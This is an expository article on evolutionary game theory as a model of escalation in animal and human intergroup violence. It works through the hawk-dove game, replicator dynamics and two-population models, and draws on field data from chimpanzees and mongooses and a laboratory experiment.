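# Evolutionary game theory as a model of escalation and strategy choice in intergroup violence

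## The hawk-dove game and how strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. In ordinary game theory, players calculate which strategy to choose, but the evolutionary version doesn't require this. More successful strategies become more common because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them, and theorists work out where this process ends. Biologists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain fights between animals. Social scientists have since applied it to people, including those who fight in groups such as gangs, crowds and armies.

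Those applications share a problem. In the simplest model of two fixed opponents, fighting fades as one side comes to attack and the other to give way, but real feuds and wars can last for decades. Most proposed explanations for this persistence modify the hawk-dove game, a simple model of conflict between animals.

### Why animals hold back

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) set out the puzzle that led to the hawk-dove game. When two males of a species fight, the winner gains mates, rank or territory, so natural selection should favour the deadliest weapons and a readiness to use them. Yet in many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has horns that point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads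 between their knees to fight.

Biologists of the time usually explained this restraint by saying that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. But a male who did use his fangs would win his contests, father more of the next generation and pass the habit on, even if this harmed the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought selection between whole groups was effective only in special circumstances, so they looked for a way restraint could benefit the individual who showed it.

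Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests on a computer. Two contestants took turns choosing a harmless tactic, a dangerous one or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Among animals that always fought dangerously, another animal that did the same averaged −19.5 points per contest, while one that fled at the first dangerous move averaged +19.5, so all-out fighting was a poor strategy once everyone had adopted it. Where the common strategy was to fight back only when attacked, none of the other four strategies scored higher than it did. The result depends on the numbers. If a dangerous move injures 90% of the time, striking first nearly always wins, and all-out fighting becomes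 stable.

### The payoffs

Later writers simplified this simulation into the hawk-dove game, which has one move and two strategies. Many accounts credit the game to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that this is not strictly correct. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) dates the game to Maynard Smith's work of 1976.

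Two contestants want the same prize, worth V. A hawk fights for it until one side wins or gets hurt. A dove displays or shares, and yields if the other side fights. When two hawks meet, the fight escalates, and each has an even chance of taking the prize or suffering the cost of defeat, C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. Two doves either split the prize or have equal chances of getting it, so each averages V/2.

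| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| a dove | 0 | V/2 |

For animals, both V and C are amounts of reproductive success. Maynard Smith (1974) explained in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that the value of a territory, for instance, is how many more offspring a bird could raise there than in the next-best place.

The original puzzle was that animals often settle contests without a real fight, and that real fights seldom cause serious injury. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* separates these two observations and notes that the classical game deals only with the first, how often animals escalate. The game takes the damage from an escalated fight as an input, C.

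### Which strategies are stable

If everyone plays dove, a few hawks will win every contest without injury, and their numbers will grow. If everyone plays hawk and C is larger than V, the hawks lose on average from fighting each other, and a few doves do better by breaking even. Neither invasion requires anyone to reason about strategy. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023) use this two-way invasion in *Half a century of evolutionary games* to show why a mixture must result.

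The general idea is that of an evolutionarily stable strategy: one that, once common, a rare alternative cannot displace. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if every alternative T falls short in one of two ways:

- T earns less against S than S itself does, so that E(T, S) < E(S, S);
- T does equally well against S, so that E(T, S) = E(S, S), but T does worse against T than S does, so that E(T, T) < E(S, T).

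The condition takes this form because newcomers, while rare, meet almost nobody except users of S. Whether they spread therefore depends on how their payoff against S compares with S's payoff against itself. Their occasional meetings with each other matter only if these two payoffs are equal. In that case, S must earn more against the newcomers than they earn against each other to keep them from spreading.

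Dove is not evolutionarily stable, since a hawk among doves earns V while a dove earns V/2. Hawk is stable if V exceeds C, because a hawk then earns (V − C)/2 against another hawk, which is more than the 0 a dove would earn. If V equals C, both earn 0 against a hawk, but hawk is still stable because it earns more than dove does against a dove. So the stable outcome is all hawk whenever the prize is worth at least as much as the cost of defeat.

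When C exceeds V, neither pure strategy is stable. Let h be the share of hawks. Then, on average,

- a hawk earns h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V;
- a dove earns (1 − h)V/2.

The hawk's payoff minus the dove's is (V − Ch)/2, where h is the share of hawks. This difference is zero at h = V/C, positive when hawks are rarer than that, and negative when they are more common. At h = V/C, the mixed equilibrium, both strategies earn the same payoff and remain in use.

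A newcomer with any other habit earns the same against the V/C mixture as the mixture earns against itself, so stability depends on the tie-break, which compares how the two do against the newcomer. Against newcomers that play hawk with some other probability q, the mixture earns C(V/C − q)²/2 more than they earn against each other. This difference is positive whether q is above or below V/C, so no alternative can spread.

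A hawk share of V/C can describe two different populations. Maynard Smith noted that a fixed fraction of individuals might always play hawk, or every individual might play hawk that fraction of the time. The average payoffs are the same, so counting hawkish acts alone would not show which population an observer was looking at.

### When the prize is worth the fight

In the all-hawk case, everyone does worse than if all had played dove. Suppose V is 12 and C is 6. Playing hawk yields more whatever the opponent does (12 rather than 6 against a dove, 3 rather than 0 against a hawk). But two hawks get 3 each, half of what they would get if both played dove.

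This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a cooperator facing a defector gets S, where T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. With dove as cooperation and hawk as defection, the hawk-dove payoffs fall in this order when V exceeds C. For repeated play, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the requirement that R exceed the average of T and S, so that players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Hawk-dove does not meet this requirement, because both values equal V/2.

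Some evidence from animals supports the all-hawk prediction. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, and at most one of them can inherit the colony. A queen that backed down would have almost no chance of reproducing, so she loses little more by dying than by retreating. Male fig wasps fight dangerously inside the fig where they hatch, and a comparison across species found more severe injuries where fewer females emerge per fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude from cases like these that dangerous fighting depends mainly on how much future reproduction a contestant stands to lose. This revises the 1973 paper, which put more weight on the threat of retaliation.

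### Following the hawks over time

The stability test identifies an end point but doesn't show how a population reaches it. To model that process, most theorists use the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Taylor and Jonker proposed them in 1978. According to Tarnita and Traulsen's *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025), they remain the field's most widely used equations half a century after it began.

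With two strategies, a hawk's advantage over the average is (1 − h) times its advantage over a dove. The growth of the hawk share is h times that, which gives

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(V − Ch)/2.

The factor h(1 − h) makes change slow when either strategy is rare, because there are few hawks to multiply or few doves to replace. The last factor determines whether the share of hawks rises or falls.

If V = 12 and C = 18, two hawks that meet lose 3 each on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 12 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 6 each.

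| Hawk share h | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Rate of change dh/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.5 | 5.4 | +0.46 |
| 0.30 | 7.5 | 4.2 | +0.69 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 3.0 | +0.38 |
| 2/3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.19 |

If one in ten members of a population is a hawk, hawks earn nearly twice what doves earn and spread quickly. As they spread, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks, until their share stops growing at two thirds. If nine in ten are hawks, hawks lose points on average while doves gain a little, so the share of hawks falls to two thirds. At that share, everyone averages 2 points per contest. Everyone would average 6 in an all-dove population, but a single hawk entering it would get 12 per contest.

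A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the basin contains every population with both hawks and doves. A population entirely of one kind does not change, because there is nobody of the other kind to multiply, but a single newcomer of that other kind is enough to start a shift toward the stable state.

Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) list four possible patterns for games with two strategies in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*. The first strategy may take over from any mixed start, the second may do so, both may persist, or the winner may depend on the population's starting mix. Hawk-dove can produce only all hawks or lasting coexistence, because a rare hawk always does better than the doves around it.

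The stag hunt is the standard example of a game whose outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies, and Sandholm (2007) also analyses it in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Suppose a hare is worth 2 to anyone who hunts one, and a stag is worth 3 to each of two hunters, but only if both hunt it. Stag hunting then spreads if more than two thirds of the population already do it, and dies out if fewer do.

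The hawk-dove result also depends on contestants coming from a single population, in which any may meet any other. Sandholm remarks that for two particular players, it would seem more natural for one to escalate and the other to display. That arrangement cannot take hold in a single population because nobody has a fixed role as the one who escalates. It can take hold when members of one side meet only members of the other and each side adapts separately, and this is how violence between fixed opponents fades.

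### What "evolution" means for people

The equation can describe imitation as well as genetic inheritance, which is the natural process to assume for animals. Suppose each person occasionally picks someone else at random and compares their latest payoffs. If the other person did better, the first switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator dynamics. A gang's habits could change this way in a season, whereas genetic change would take many generations.

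A third process is individual learning, in which people repeat what has brought them rewards. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* points out that the equations for reward learning and natural selection are formally similar, but stresses that the processes are fundamentally different. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* models human behaviour in general as a combination of imitation and trial and error. It recommends this approach for routine choices and for situations, such as crowds, where people spend little time on analysis and take their cue from others. The approach is less clearly suited to an offensive that a general staff plans for months.

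The payoffs are harder to measure for people than for animals. An animal's wounds and meals can both be converted into expected offspring, but money, injury and death in human conflicts have no such common scale. Maynard Smith saw this as a major difficulty. If strategies spread by imitation, V and C have to measure what the imitators notice and care about, which may differ a good deal from the real losses from fighting.

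With only two strategies, the direction of change depends only on which has the higher payoff. Any gradual process in which that strategy spreads will therefore take a mixed population to a hawk share of V/C when C exceeds V, and to all hawks otherwise. The speeds in the table, however, depend on the replicator equation. The process must be gradual because, if everyone switched at once to whichever strategy had just had the higher payoff, the population in the example would alternate between all hawks and all doves forever.

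With more than two strategies, the choice of learning rule can change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes plausible rules under which a strategy survives even though it is always inferior to another. The outcome also depends on whether players meet at random. When Nowak and May had players on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours, defectors took over at some payoffs, but cooperators survived in patches at others. Gangs that fight only neighbouring gangs are closer to this grid than to a population that mixes at random.

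### Populations of individuals and populations of groups

So far the contestants have been individuals, but in a model of violence between groups they can also be the groups themselves. If the contestants are individuals, h can mean the share of people who fight when their group meets another, and a strategy spreads or fades according to what happens to the people who use it. If they are groups, such as the gangs of a large city, h can mean the share of gangs that attack. V might then be control of a drug market, and C includes gang members killed or injured. Hawkishness spreads when other gangs copy a successful attacker, or when beaten gangs dissolve and the new ones that form resemble the winners.

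The algebra is the same for individuals and groups, but applying it to groups requires more assumptions. The replicator equation describes a very large population, whereas a city has only dozens of gangs, so chance outcomes in a few fights can push the hawk share well away from V/C. The group version also treats each gang as a single decision-maker with one set of gains and losses, although the member who gets shot may not be the one who profits from the drug market. Maynard Smith and Price did not accept benefit to the species as a sufficient explanation for a stag's restraint, and by the same reasoning, benefit to the gang is not enough to explain why one of its members would attack.

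## How gains, defeats and casualties change the amount of violence

If each side counts as a single contestant, the hawk-dove game predicts how much fighting there will be at given stakes. When C exceeds V, the share of hawks settles at V/C. If contestants from one population meet at random, two hawks therefore fight in (V/C)² of encounters. The loser of each fight suffers a loss of C, so the expected loss per encounter, for both sides together, is (V/C)² × C, or V²/C.

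So when defeat is more harmful, fighting does less damage overall. In the earlier example, with V = 12 and C = 18, 4/9 of encounters become fights and the expected loss per encounter is 8. If C doubles to 36, each fight does twice the harm, but only 1/9 of encounters become fights, so the expected loss falls to 4.

When C is below V, the relationship reverses. Everyone plays hawk, every encounter is a fight, and the expected loss is simply C.

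| C (with V = 12) | Hawk share | Encounters that become fights | Expected loss per encounter | Average payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | all | 3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1 | all | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | all | 12 | 0 |
| 18 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 8 | 2 |
| 36 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4 | 4 |
| 72 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 2 | 5 |

Total damage peaks when C, the harm from losing a fight, equals V, the value of the prize. At that point, losses from fighting cancel out the whole prize, and contestants gain nothing on average. Body armour or better hospitals make defeat less harmful, so they reduce total damage if C was already below V but can increase it if C was above V.

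A more valuable prize increases fighting until everyone is a hawk, with the share of contests that become fights rising with the square of V. With C at 36, raising V from 12 to 18 increases that share from 1/9 to 1/4 and the expected loss from 4 to 9. Past V = C/2, a more valuable prize lowers each side's average payoff. Each side averages 4.5 when the prize is worth 18, but only 2.5 when it is worth 30, because the added losses from fighting exceed the increase in the prize's value.

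### Before the hawk share catches up

These figures describe populations that have had time to adjust. Suppose new weapons double C from 18 to 36 overnight. At first, two thirds of the population still play hawk, so 4/9 of encounters still become fights, and the expected loss jumps from 8 to 16. Hawks now do much worse than doves, so their share starts to fall. Once the hawk share drops below about 47%, the expected loss is lower than it was before the change, and the loss eventually settles at 4.

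The reverse happens when defeat becomes less harmful. If C falls from 36 to 18, the expected loss first halves, from 4 to 2, and then climbs to 8 as hawks spread. Someone who compared only the weeks before and after the change would see the fall in losses but miss the rise over the following years.

Deaths need not follow the total loss either, because C also includes wounds and lost property. Suppose the wounds and lost property from a defeat count as 18, and a death counts as 100. If 9% of defeats are fatal, C is 27 and there are about 18 deaths per thousand encounters. If 18% are fatal, there are 20 deaths per thousand, and if 36% are fatal, there are about 18. As fights become more lethal, the number of deaths starts to fall only when deaths account for more than half of C. Below that point, making fights more lethal reduces the number of fights but kills more people.

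### Who pays, and what winners gain

In the standard game, only the loser is injured. In *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes*, both hawks are injured, but the payoff is still (V − C)/2. That is correct if C is the combined damage to the two fighters. If each of them suffers the full C, the combined damage is 2C, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/(2C), and the expected loss is V²/(2C). These results depend only on the combined damage, not on how it is split between winner and loser, since each hawk is equally likely to win or lose.

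Winners often have casualties too, which matters to anyone estimating C from casualty counts. In their 2022 review of conflict between animal groups, *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences*, Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues describe acacia ant colonies that won their battles but lost so many workers that they were less able to defend themselves afterwards. Counting only the losers' dead would make the estimate of C too low and the predicted amount of fighting too high.

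Status, by contrast, raises the hawk share. If the winner of an escalated fight gains S in standing as well as the prize, the share rises to V/(C − S). The effect is much larger if status is relative, so that the side that prevails gains S and the other loses S, even without a fight. A dove that yields then loses standing as well as the prize, and a hawk that faces down a dove gains both. The hawk share becomes (V + 2S)/C, the same as if the prize had grown by 2S, even though the two sides together gain no status.

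| Assumption (V = 12, C = 36) | Hawk share | Encounters that become fights | Expected injury loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loser pays | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4 |
| Both sides pay 36 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 2 |
| The winner of a fight also gains 6 in status | 0.4 | 0.16 | 5.8 |
| Whoever prevails gains 6 in status and the other side loses 6 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 16 |

Some animals get a social reward for fighting, though often for taking part rather than for winning. During long contests between groups, female vervet monkeys are friendly to males who join in and aggressive toward those who hold back. In other species, according to Morris-Drake and colleagues, males may be rewarded with matings. Such rewards offset part of C for the individual fighter, which is one reason a group's costs can differ from its members' costs.

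In *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games*, the value of a gain or loss depends on a player's existing wealth. Doves then survive even when V is at least as large as C, and when V is smaller than C there are more of them than in the standard game. The sudden switch to all hawks at C = V and the sharp peak in damage that comes with it are therefore features of the simplest version of the game.

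### When the losers die

A hawk's death lowers the average payoff from playing hawk and also leaves one fewer hawk in the population. In models of animals, these are the same effect, because C is already measured in lost offspring and subtracting the deaths again would count them twice. They are separate effects when strategies spread by imitation.

The outcome then depends on who replaces the dead. Suppose each contestant has one encounter per unit of time, the loser of an escalated fight dies with probability d, and newcomers have the same mix of hawks and doves as everyone else. Let s be the speed of imitation. The hawk share then settles at V/(C + d/s), so deaths have the same effect as a higher C, and the effect is larger when people are slow to copy each other. With V = 12, C = 36 and d/s = 12, hawks fall from a third of the population to a quarter, and escalated fights fall from 1/9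 of encounters to 1/16. But if a gang replaces every dead gunman with another gunman, the hawk share stays at V/C.

People who copy whoever seems to be doing well may also overlook deaths, because they can only look at those who are still alive, and the surviving hawks have been luckier than average. If everyone ignores deaths when choosing whom to copy, deaths can limit the number of hawks only by removing hawks from the population.

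Haq, Schimit and Broom (2024), in *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation*, model a finite population under two rules. In one, contestants with high payoffs reproduce more often, and their offspring replace others regardless of those others' payoffs. In the other, reproduction is random and contestants with low payoffs are more likely to be replaced. They find that hawks generally do worse because contests can involve more than two individuals.

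### More than two contestants

*Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) models a group of N randomly drawn individuals who find a prize worth V. If all are doves, they share it equally. If there are any hawks, the doves leave with nothing and the hawks fight until one of them takes the prize and each of the others loses C. With n hawks, each hawk's average payoff is (V − (n − 1)C)/n.

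In a population of only hawks, every gathering has one winner and N − 1 losers. Doves can invade when the hawks' average payoff falls below zero, which happens when C exceeds V/(N − 1). If V = 12, C must exceed 12 for doves to survive in pairs, but only 3 in groups of five. With V = 12 and C = 18, the hawk share drops from two thirds in pairs to about 24% in groups of five. The expected loss per gathering hardly changes (7.9 instead of 8), but it is spread over five contestants instead of two.

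Each of these hawks fights every other hawk present, which looks more like a brawl than a battle between two gangs. Chen and colleagues' second version adds collective defence. If doves make up at least a share T of the gathering, they drive the hawks out, take a loss for each hawk they expel, and split what remains. Unlike doves in the usual sense, these fight when there are enough of them.

The threshold can make the outcome depend on the starting mix of hawks and doves. Suppose that V = 12 and that three doves in a group of five are enough to expel the hawks. Losing to another hawk lowers a hawk's payoff by 2, and the doves' payoff falls by 1 for each hawk they expel. Hawks cannot invade a population of doves, because a lone hawk among four doves gets nothing. Doves cannot invade a population of hawks either, because a lone dove among four hawks gets nothing while the hawks average 0.8.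 The tipping point is at about 38% doves, so a population that starts with 40% doves ends up all dove, and one that starts with 35% ends up all hawk.

Chen and colleagues find that doves benefit when hawks do more harm to each other, while hawks benefit when doves suffer more harm in expelling them. A rise in total deaths could therefore be followed by either more or less violence, depending on whether the deaths occurred in fights between hawks or in fights to expel them. The two kinds of harm can also produce a third pattern, in which the population ends up with either doves alone or a lasting mixture. Chen and colleagues suspect that the threshold would be very high in nature, but their paper is theoretical and does not estimate it for any species.

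### When fighting ability evolves too

The models so far treat C as fixed, but it can change as weapons and bodies change. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* gives each contestant an inherited trait, m, that affects both its probability of winning and how much harm it suffers if it loses. Natural selection then acts on this trait as well as on the choice between hawk and dove. The paper's starting hypothesis was that evolution would make escalated fights less damaging, just as it makes them less frequent.

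Let V be the value of winning and C the harm from losing a fight. If behaviour adjusts much faster than the trait that determines C, the hawk share keeps returning to V/C as C changes. The hawk share multiplied by C therefore always equals V, a relationship described as a kind of "conservation law". As fights become more dangerous, they become less frequent, and vice versa. This constant product is the loss a hawk would expect per encounter if it lost every fight. Actual damage per encounter is V²/C, so it falls as C rises.

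In the paper's worked example, the prize is worth 1, and a contestant with trait m₁ beats one with trait m₂ with probability m₁/(m₁ + m₂). The first contestant's cost of losing is 4 + 16(m₁ + m₂ − 1)(m₁ − m₂). More of the trait always improves the odds of winning, but beyond a certain level it also increases the cost of losing, as when courage becomes recklessness. The two effects balance at m = 5/8. Contestants with equal traits always face a cost of 4, so a quarter of them play hawk, and evolution of the trait does not make fights safer. Two further examples in the supplement have stable points where the cost is at a local maximum and a local minimum.

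The same approach can change which game the contestants are playing. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models two predators hunting together and shows that evolving body size can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a hawk-dove game, and then into a game where individual and common interests no longer conflict. The model is about hunting, not fighting, but V and C could presumably change in a similar way, moving contestants between "always fight" and "sometimes fight".

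The assumption about speed looks doubtful for human weapons. A new type of gun can reach a city's gangs in months, perhaps faster than their habits change. If so, the temporary jump in losses described above could matter more than where the population eventually settles.

### Deaths across species

The game predicts that deadly fights will be rare if the loss from dying far exceeds the value of the prize. Some species fit this prediction well. Morris-Drake and colleagues report that green woodhoopoes, an African bird species, settle contests between groups almost entirely by calls and displays. Pied babblers fight physically in about 10% of contests and rarely die in these fights.

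In other species, by contrast, conflict between groups caused 17% of adult deaths in one chimpanzee population and 10% in banded mongooses, small carnivores that live in groups of a few dozen. Contests between colonies of some dampwood termites are also often lethal.

The chimpanzee figure comes from Gombe in Tanzania and is based on small numbers. *Causes of death in the Kasekela chimpanzees of Gombe National Park, Tanzania* (Williams, Lonsdorf and colleagues, 2008) analysed 47 years of records covering 130 deaths. Attacks by other chimpanzees caused 20% of the deaths with a known cause, but this includes killings within the community. Violence between communities killed at least seven adults and was concentrated in two periods. At Kanyawara in Uganda, *Risk factors for respiratory illness in a community of wild chimpanzees* attributes only three of 29 deaths with a probable cause to attacks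 by other chimpanzees. Illness was the leading cause of death at both sites.

A single conflict can change such figures a great deal. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the very large Ngogo group in Uganda split in two, after which one half repeatedly attacked the other. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) puts the death toll at at least 24, including seven adult males. A recent report, *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, shows that encounters between groups can be lethal even in a species known for tolerating its neighbours.

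The prediction is about fights per encounter, so a large share of deaths from intergroup fights doesn't by itself contradict it. That share also depends on how often groups meet, how many fights are fatal and what else kills the animals. For banded mongooses, *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* gives estimates from 0.7 to 4.1 contests per group per month. If 45% of contests became physical, each group would have about four to 22 fights a year.

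That 45% comes from *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (Rayner, Green and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 633 contests over 21 years. Of these, 230 became physical, 280 did not, and the notes on the other 123 were too vague to tell. About 9% of all contests led to serious injury or death. So mongooses fight more often than babblers even though their fights are more dangerous, the opposite of what a difference in C alone would produce.

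The game can accommodate this if mongooses have more to gain. Their fight rate of 45% implies a hawk share of about 67%, so C would be one and a half times V. For babblers, a rate of 10% implies that C is about three times V. Mongoose groups fight over food and fertile females, so a high V is plausible. However, many chimpanzee killings occur in raids where the attackers greatly outnumber their victims and risk little, so those deaths are a poor measure of what attackers expect to lose.

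How often a species has minor fights is also a poor guide to how often it kills. *Origins of violence*, a comparison across primates, found that different types of lethal aggression evolved together, especially among males, but that mild aggression did not evolve with them. The bites and scuffles that make up most of many field records may therefore have a different V and C from the rare lethal attacks, and a game with only one kind of escalated fight cannot represent that difference.

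### Measuring the prize and the cost

The argument easily becomes circular. For mongooses and babblers, the ratio of V to C is calculated from how often the animals fight, so it cannot also explain how often they fight. Almost any rate of fighting between 0 and 100% would yield some ratio, and a biologist could then find a reason why the prize was large or the danger small. Morris-Drake and colleagues acknowledge that explanations for differences between species, including their own, are often devised after the fact.

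Rayner and colleagues had no data on how long contests lasted, so they used escalation as a stand-in for cost. This was reasonable for testing whether groups judge their own strength or compare it with their rivals'. It would not work as a test of the V/C formula, which is meant to predict escalation.

The model is even harder to test against total damage. If total damage rises after weapons become deadlier, C may have been below V. If it falls, C may have been above V. If it rises and then falls, the population may have been adjusting to the deadlier weapons. The model can fit all three outcomes unless someone has measured V and C beforehand in the same units.

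Researchers can sometimes measure V separately. Before the Ngogo chimpanzees split, they had killed many of their neighbours and taken part of their land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* found that females then had more young and that more infants survived. These gains are measured in reproductive success, as the game requires, and the measurement doesn't rely on how often the animals fought. But the gains combine the value of the land with the benefit of having fewer hostile neighbours, who sometimes kill infants. The standard game leaves out the second benefit because its prize is the same whether the loser lives or dies.

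Testing the weaker prediction that a larger V leads to more fighting requires knowing only that one prize is worth more than another. Mountain gorillas and two species of monkey, for example, have more intense contests in the core of their territory, where food is generally more plentiful, than at its edges. In an experiment, pied babblers given extra food in the lean season responded more strongly to a simulated intrusion by a rival group. The game predicts this if V/C rose, but the experiment does not show whether it rose because the territory was now worth more or because fighting did less harm to well-fed birds.

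## Two opposing populations that adapt to each other

In a single population, hawks meet each other more often as they become more common, which limits their spread. This limit is absent when two gangs fight only each other. Hawks in the same gang never face one another, so their payoff depends on how many hawks the other gang has.

Let h₁ and h₂ be the hawk shares on the two sides. By playing hawk instead of dove, a member of side 1 gains (V − Ch₂)/2 on average, and a member of side 2 gains (V − Ch₁)/2. The replicator dynamics become a pair of linked equations:

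- dh₁/dt = h₁(1 − h₁)(V − Ch₂)/2
- dh₂/dt = h₂(1 − h₂)(V − Ch₁)/2

The share of hawks on each side rises while the other side's share is below V/C and falls while it is above. If V is at least as large as C, neither share can exceed V/C, so both sides become all hawks and the fighting between them never fades.

### Why the mixed equilibrium is unstable

With V = 12 and C = 18, neither side changes if both have exactly two thirds hawks. But suppose chance pushes side 1 up to 70% and side 2 down to 63%. Members of side 2 now face so many hawks that doves do better, and side 2's hawk share falls further. Members of side 1 face fewer hawks, so their hawk share rises further. Each change reinforces the other, and the gap between the two hawk shares grows.

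If chance had pushed both sides up to 70%, both would have fallen back towards two thirds. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle because a marble on a horse's saddle rolls back to the middle from the front or rear but falls off at the sides.

Let x and y be the deviations of h₁ and h₂ from V/C. Close to the equilibrium, dx/dt is about −ky and dy/dt is about −kx, where k = V(C − V)/(2C). Adding the two equations shows that x + y shrinks at rate k, and subtracting them shows that the gap between the sides, x − y, grows at rate k. Because this growth is exponential, making the initial gap ten times smaller only adds a fixed delay, so closely matched sides fight for longer but not indefinitely.

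Once more than two thirds of side 1 and less than two thirds of side 2 are hawks, side 1's hawk share can only rise and side 2's can only fall. They end with side 1 all hawk and side 2 all dove, and nobody gains by switching. A dove on side 2 gets nothing, but would average −3 as a hawk. A hawk on side 1 gets 12, but would get 6 as a dove. The reverse arrangement is stable for the same reason.

### Two starting points

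The diagonal, where both sides have the same hawk share, separates the basins of attraction of these two outcomes. The table follows one path on each side of the diagonal. With these payoffs, h₁²(1 − h₁) divided by h₂²(1 − h₂) stays constant along a path, which is enough to calculate every row.

| Path | Side 1 hawks | Side 2 hawks | Encounters that become fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly peaceful start | 50% | 40% | 20% |
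| | 67% | 46% | 31% |
| | 77% | 43% | 33% |
| | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| | 99% | 9% | 9% |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Violent start | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| | 67% | 90% | 60% |
| | 50% | 92% | 46% |
| | 10% | 99.5% | 10% |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On the first path, hawks spread on both sides until two thirds of side 1 are hawks. Side 2's hawk share then starts to fall, but fights keep becoming more common for a while because side 1 is still gaining hawks. Someone watching only the early part would see a conflict getting steadily worse.

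On the second path, the share of hawks falls on both sides at first. It drops below two thirds on side 1 while it is still 90% on side 2, and from then on it rises again on side 2. A difference of five percentage points at the start determines which side gives way.

If one side adapts faster, it can end up as the hawks despite starting with fewer of them than the other side, or as the doves despite starting with more hawks. The faster side tends to reach two thirds hawks first and become the hawkish side if both start out peaceful, but if both start out violent, it tends to drop below two thirds first and become the doves.

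Either way, the fighting eventually stops, and the hawkish side then takes the whole prize of 12 in every encounter while the other side gets nothing. The side that yields is worse off than it would be at the mixed equilibrium, where fighting would continue but each side would average 2. Its members might do better if they all fought until the other side backed down, but a member who fought alone would only get hurt.

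### The experiment in Santa Cruz

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested these predictions on 94 students, in seven sessions of 12 people and one of 10. Each session had twenty two-minute periods. The payoffs used V = 12 and C = 18, with 3 points added to every payoff so that nobody could lose money. Two hawks therefore got 0 each, two doves got 9 each, and a hawk facing a dove got 15 while the dove got 3.

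Players could switch between the two strategies, labelled A and B, at any moment. The screen showed them their opponents' average strategy, and they earned points continuously against it. In ten of the periods, each player faced everyone else in the session. In the other ten, the software split the players into two fixed halves, and each player faced only the other half. Half the sessions began with one rule and half with the other. The instructions described both rules, but nobody told the players which one applied or when it changed.

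| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in hawk share between the two halves | 23 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency (points earned as a share of the maximum) | 55% | 77% |
| Predicted efficiency | 56% | 100% |

With one population, hawk play reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. The 23-point gap between the two halves is about what chance would produce when comparing six people with six others. With two populations, the gap kept widening, and in 71 of the 72 periods the researchers checked, one half finished above two thirds hawks and the other below. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone earns the same, stayed very low with one population but reached 27.5% with two, compared with a predicted 33.3%.

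Efficiency equals the share of encounters without a fight, because two hawks earned nothing and any other pair earned 18 points between them. By the end of a period, fights made up about 45% of encounters with one population and 23% with two. The 23% is only slightly below the 25% at which every period began, when the software gave each player a random strategy. With two populations, fighting rose and then fell, and it was still falling when the period ended.

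Separation was also incomplete. On average, one player on the hawkish side still played dove, and one or two on the yielding side still played hawk. Oprea and colleagues point out that players on the yielding side had less reason to conform. At full separation, a player on that side who switches to hawk loses only 3 points, while a player on the hawkish side who switches to dove loses 6.

They also noticed a burst of hawk play in the first 10 or 15 seconds of the two-population periods, which was strongest in the later periods. They liken it to a vendetta that gradually fades, and ask whether smaller groups or a stronger sense of "us" and "them" would prolong it. The equations predict part of the burst, because hawk play should rise towards two thirds when both sides start near 50% hawks. But they don't explain why players who had already settled into unequal roles didn't return to them,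 or why hawk play sometimes went above two thirds. Vendettas could account for both, but so could an attempt by the losing side to reverse the result, and the experiment did not measure motives.

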